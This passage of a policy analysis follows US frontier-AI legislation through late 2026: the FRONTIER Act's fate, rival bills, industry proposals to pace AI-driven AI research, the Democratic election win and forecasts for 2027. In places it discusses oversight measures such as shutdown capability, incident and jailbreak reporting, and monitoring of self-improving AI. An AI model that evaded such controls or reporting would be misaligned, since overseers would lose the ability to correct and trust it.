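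| CREATE AI Act (H.R. 2385) | 29–0 | Give researchers shared computing power and data | The national pool of computing resources |
| READ AI Models Act (H.R. 6461) | 35–0 | Create voluntary templates for documenting AI models | The pilot program on model documentation |
| NSF AI Education Act (H.R. 5351) | 33–0 | Fund scholarships, fellowships and training | AI teaching and scholarships |
| LIFT AI Act (H.R. 5584) | 34–1 | Fund AI lessons and teacher training in schools | AI teaching and scholarships |
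| Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act (H.R. 8893) | 35–0 | Support standards for identifying AI-generated content | Voluntary guidelines on the same subject |

The other four deal with federal data, training people to work on trustworthy AI, voluntary reports of flaws in AI systems, and the energy and water that data centers use. None of the ten, as the committee describes them, puts a binding duty on AI developers or overrides a state law. That probably explains the votes, since members who disagreed completely about preemption could all support measures such as scholarships.

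In considering H.R. 9363, the committee agreed unanimously that CAISI should exist but did not agree in public on how to pay for expanding it. Obernolte offered one amendment to raise the center's authorized budget to $100 million, the figure in the June draft, and another to let it hire enough technical experts for its work, but he withdrew both. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, withdrew an amendment on the center's funding and the repayment of its loans. Members often withdraw amendments because the chair has promised to discuss them later, so the withdrawals don't prove that anyone opposed the money.

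The committee expanded CAISI's work. It accepted an amendment by George Whitesides, a California Democrat, that requires the center to assess how well AI systems can do AI research on their own. Another, from Bill Foster of Illinois, calls for standards for AI agents, and a third adds research into how models reach their answers.

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Ten of them are almost certainly the Science Committee's bills. The eleventh is harder to identify. The article's subheading mentions a measure on transparency, incident reports and outside audits for advanced AI developers, which sounds like the FRONTIER Act. However, the House record from the week before shows no action on that bill after its referral, so the subheading is not enough to conclude that it had cleared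 committee.

The ten bills were waiting for House leaders to schedule them, and opposition had little to do with the delay. Bills with votes like 35–0 are well suited to the faster House procedure that needs two-thirds support, and a floor vote on each might have taken less than an hour. That same week, House leaders made time for a bill on who pays for the electricity that data centers use, a subject that mattered more to voters two months before an election.

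### Rival bills

The FRONTIER Act also had a lot of competition. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Only a few dealt with the same dangers.

The AI Kill Switch Act came from Ted Lieu, the draft's most prominent Democratic critic, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users or shut a system down, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that an incident had occurred. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could act before an incident, but would have to show that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Kill Switch Act doesn't require that difficult prediction, but waiting for an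 incident could be too late if the first one is very bad. Steptoe's summaries mention preemption where other bills include it, but its summary of this one doesn't, so Moran was evidently willing to regulate AI companies without asking for preemption in return.

Moran's own AI Incident Reporting Act is narrower. The Commerce Department would decide which models could threaten national security or public health, and their developers would have seven days to report certain activity. The FRONTIER Act has a shorter reporting deadline and sets its initial threshold in the law.

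Two Senate bills would change liability for AI harm in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would let people sue developers and deployers in federal court for harm caused by their AI systems. Republican Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would give developers immunity if they met certain conditions. The FRONTIER Act would neither create a right to sue nor give developers immunity.

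A bill from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would go much further than any of these. It would stop the construction of AI data centers until Congress passed laws requiring, among other things, federal approval of AI products before release. These measures are much stricter than the FRONTIER Act's audits, but the bill had almost no chance in a Republican Congress.

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, an antitrust bill with sponsors from both parties in both chambers, may matter more than its low profile suggests. Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. The bill would let AI companies share information about security risks and, after giving written notice, agree to delay or limit the release of a high-risk model.

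Several ideas that Obernolte and Trahan dropped in July also exist as separate bills. One would make large companies report layoffs related to AI, and another, which Lieu co-sponsors, would raise penalties for fraud committed with AI. Neither had moved past introduction by August, nor had Obernolte's whistleblower bill. The House did pass the KIDS Act in June, which includes chatbot rules written by Erin Houchin, one of the FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsors.

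The competition was tougher by December, when Transformer counted three serious frontier AI bills that would leave stronger state laws in place. Democrats who wanted federal safety rules no longer had to accept preemption to support a serious bill.

### No visible attempt at preemption in the year-end bills

Supporters of preemption had tried to use the annual defense bill in 2025, and it offered another chance in 2026. The House passed its $1.15 trillion defense bill in July, mostly along party lines, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that in mid-October the Senate's version had still not advanced beyond its Armed Services Committee. The two chambers were therefore likely to settle the final text after the election, when leaders often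 add unrelated provisions.

No attempt to add AI preemption seems to have become public by early December, including in the spending bills. The Senate's defense spending bill was still a draft for committee members in mid-November, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). Leaders negotiate these bills in private and can add provisions in the last few days, so the lack of a public attempt is weak evidence that none is planned, although the 2025 attempt was already public in November.

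Another attempt would also have faced worse politics. Republicans still needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and after November 3 Democrats could expect to write their own AI law within months, so they would have wanted major concessions in exchange for preemption. Some Republicans might reasonably have reconsidered the FRONTIER Act, since its limited preemption was probably the most they would be offered for years. Doing so would also have made sense for AI companies if they still cared mainly about state safety laws.

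### AI company leaders ask for more than the bill

By the autumn, several of the companies that had stayed silent about the FRONTIER Act were asking for stricter rules than it contained. Workers at the leading AI companies started this push on July 28, five days after the bill was introduced, by publishing *Pacing the Frontier*. The statement asked the U.S. government to support an international effort on automated AI development, in which AI systems build their successors. The workers wanted tools that would let governments and companies "deliberately pace" this development. More than 1,300 people had signed by late August, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides.

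Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, responded with the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. MeriTalk reported that the bill would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can carry out AI research by themselves. This provision resembles the amendment Whitesides had already added to H.R. 9363. A new provision would let federal evaluators ask companies in government testing agreements for their internal figures on AI-driven development and how they calculated them. Those figures would be useful because an evaluator who tests a finished model can't easily tell how much of the development work another model did.

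The FRONTIER Act addresses this subject only through its quarterly reports on companies' internal use of models. If AI research speeds up as much as the signers fear, a lot could change in the three months between reports.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September and won support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In November he set out what Congress should do, in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed:

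- mandatory risk assessments and testing by outsiders
- evaluators who work inside the companies
- government power to block risky training
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

Amodei opposes a general pause. The FRONTIER Act already has versions of the first and third items in his plan, though its emergency orders would require an imminent catastrophic risk. It has nothing like his waiting period. If a company finished a model in March that was far better at research than its predecessor, the bill would let it use the model to develop the next generation that same day, while Amodei's plan would make it wait until May or June.

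David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," Axios reported, meaning that a company was trying to shape the rules for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic could pay for evaluators and withstand delays more easily than a new competitor could. But whether the rules would give Anthropic an advantage depends on whom they cover. The FRONTIER Act's strictest duties would apply to perhaps five companies, presumably including Anthropic, so a law with similar thresholds would mostly burden the company that asked for it and its largest rivals.

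On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal, that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reported that they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold, that measure would cover models trained very efficiently. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 that companies could easily game perplexity and that it misses much of what makes a model capable. Such an agreement between competitors might also need the antitrust exemption that Congress had not yet passed.

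Brockman's part in this is a little surprising because he and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that wants a single federal law to preempt the states, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). But someone can want strict federal limits and no state ones. Neither Amodei's plan nor OpenAI's endorses the FRONTIER Act, but the plans made it harder for Republicans to argue that its audits would cripple the industry.

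### The November elections

Democrats won the House and the Senate on November 3 and will take control in January 2027. The next morning, Hashim wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that they might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats.

AI's role in the Democrats' win is uncertain. An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage, who runs the Higher Ground Institute. Voters also voted against the data center industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the win at least partly to anxiety about AI. Hashim thinks AI did not decide people's votes except in certain local contests.

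He may well be right, despite the poll. The poll covered AI and data centers together, so it would have counted a voter who was angry about electricity bills but had never thought about catastrophic risk. People can also call several issues major factors in the same vote. None of these results shows that voters wanted audits of frontier models, let alone had a view on preemption.

Campaign money may have influenced members of Congress more directly. By Gage's count on November 6, groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the elections. Groups that favor light regulation spent $27.9 million of that, and groups worried about AI's safety or economic effects spent $44.4 million. All eleven candidates targeted by two groups in the second camp lost. Many of them might have lost anyway in an election this lopsided, but politicians tend to notice such a record. Members who had feared that voting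 for AI regulation would bring attack ads now had some reason to fear that voting against it would.

### What the elections mean for the bill

The FRONTIER Act will die on January 3 unless both chambers pass it first. In early December, that left about four weeks, including the holidays, and no committee had approved the bill. Democrats also had less reason to help pass it, because any concession they made to Republican leaders in December might be unnecessary in January.

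Someone will therefore have to introduce it again. Trahan has already started, and she doesn't plan to bring back the same text. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, says that requirements like the bill's once felt like "the best we could hope for" under Republican control but are now "table stakes," the minimum for joining the debate. She lists these changes:

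- Independent evaluators would have "embedded access" to the largest AI companies.
- Developers would have to report near misses as well as critical safety incidents.
- The government could order specific fixes, or pause a model, if a developer failed to deal adequately with catastrophic risk.

The second change could restore some of the reports on failed safeguards that the sponsors removed in July, depending on how Trahan defines a near miss. A jailbreak that exposed dangerous information but hurt nobody might count as one. The third change would partly meet Bullock's request for a duty to fix the problems auditors find, and the government would no longer have to wait until a catastrophe was imminent.

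The first change resembles Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside the companies. She also shares his concern about AI that improves itself and names it as one of the risks behind the update. The timing suggests she was responding to the same events. A month earlier METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had estimated that the pace of improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely because AI was speeding up the company's own research, according to Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*

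Preemption will be awkward for her. She writes that if the earlier attempts to block state laws had succeeded, the country would have lost the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. But the FRONTIER Act would override the main duties in those laws and replace them with federal ones. She also says that California will soon certify independent evaluators and that New York's governor wants to build on the RAISE Act, so the states would lose more from a preemption clause in 2027 than they would have in June 2026.

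Obernolte's role is unclear, because he was the bill's lead sponsor but Trahan writes that "I am updating" it. A stronger version would test the support of all three Republican backers. Franklin, who had stressed how few companies the bill would burden, might object to giving a federal official so much discretion to order fixes. Houchin's support may depend on what happens to preemption.

Control of the committees will change too. If House Democrats follow their usual practice and both members return, Frank Pallone will chair Energy and Commerce and Lofgren will chair Science. Pallone has defended state AI laws, but he also worked with Guthrie on the KIDS Act, so he doesn't oppose all bipartisan technology bills. Pallone and Lofgren both belong to the Democratic AI commission, so Trahan's bill may again have to compete for a markup, this time against the commission's promised framework and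 with her own party deciding.

### Forecasts for 2027

Hashim made the most specific prediction. He suspects that Congress will pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. He expects it to include tough safety standards, narrower preemption, and mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. The FRONTIER Act has no approval requirement, so such a bill would be a much bigger change than adding a few powers to it. He thinks strict liability for developers or limits on data center construction may also be possible.

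He argues that Senate Democrats, with 56 seats, would need only four Republicans to end debate. He also expects some Republicans to feel freer to defy Trump after such a heavy defeat. The industry's political groups did badly, so members have less to fear from them.

This makes a strong law more likely, but a few months looks optimistic. New committees have to organize and hold hearings, and Trahan was still changing her text in December. Democrats may also split. Two days after his forecast, Hashim, Irwin and colleagues predicted that pressure to deliver results would probably make the party "fracture," because many different kinds of Democrats had won and they agreed on little. They argue that AI policy will have to improve how voters feel in their daily lives. A confidential incident report to the Commerce Department won't do that, so some Democrats may prefer to work on jobs, electricity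 prices or chatbots.

Other forecasts are more cautious. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda and lead to hearings and subpoenas, which the House can pursue without the Senate or the president. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the elections could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws. The two could coexist if Congress set one standard for frontier models while states continued to write different rules for chatbots, hiring software and medical AI.

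Whether Trump would sign a bill is the largest uncertainty. Hashim suggests that Trump might blame his advisers for the defeat and replace them, and that AI companies will soften their opposition because they expect a Democratic president after 2028. Either could lead him to sign a bill he would have refused a year earlier. The companies do seem to be softening. The White House does not seem to be changing its position so far, since Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan within weeks of the election.

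Democrats probably could not override a veto without substantial Republican support. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even on Hashim's highest figures, and with every Democrat in favor, they would need 29 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Trump could therefore use his veto to bargain for preempting state AI laws, which he has wanted to do since 2025. Trahan could be discussing preemption again in 2027, this time with the president instead of Obernolte.
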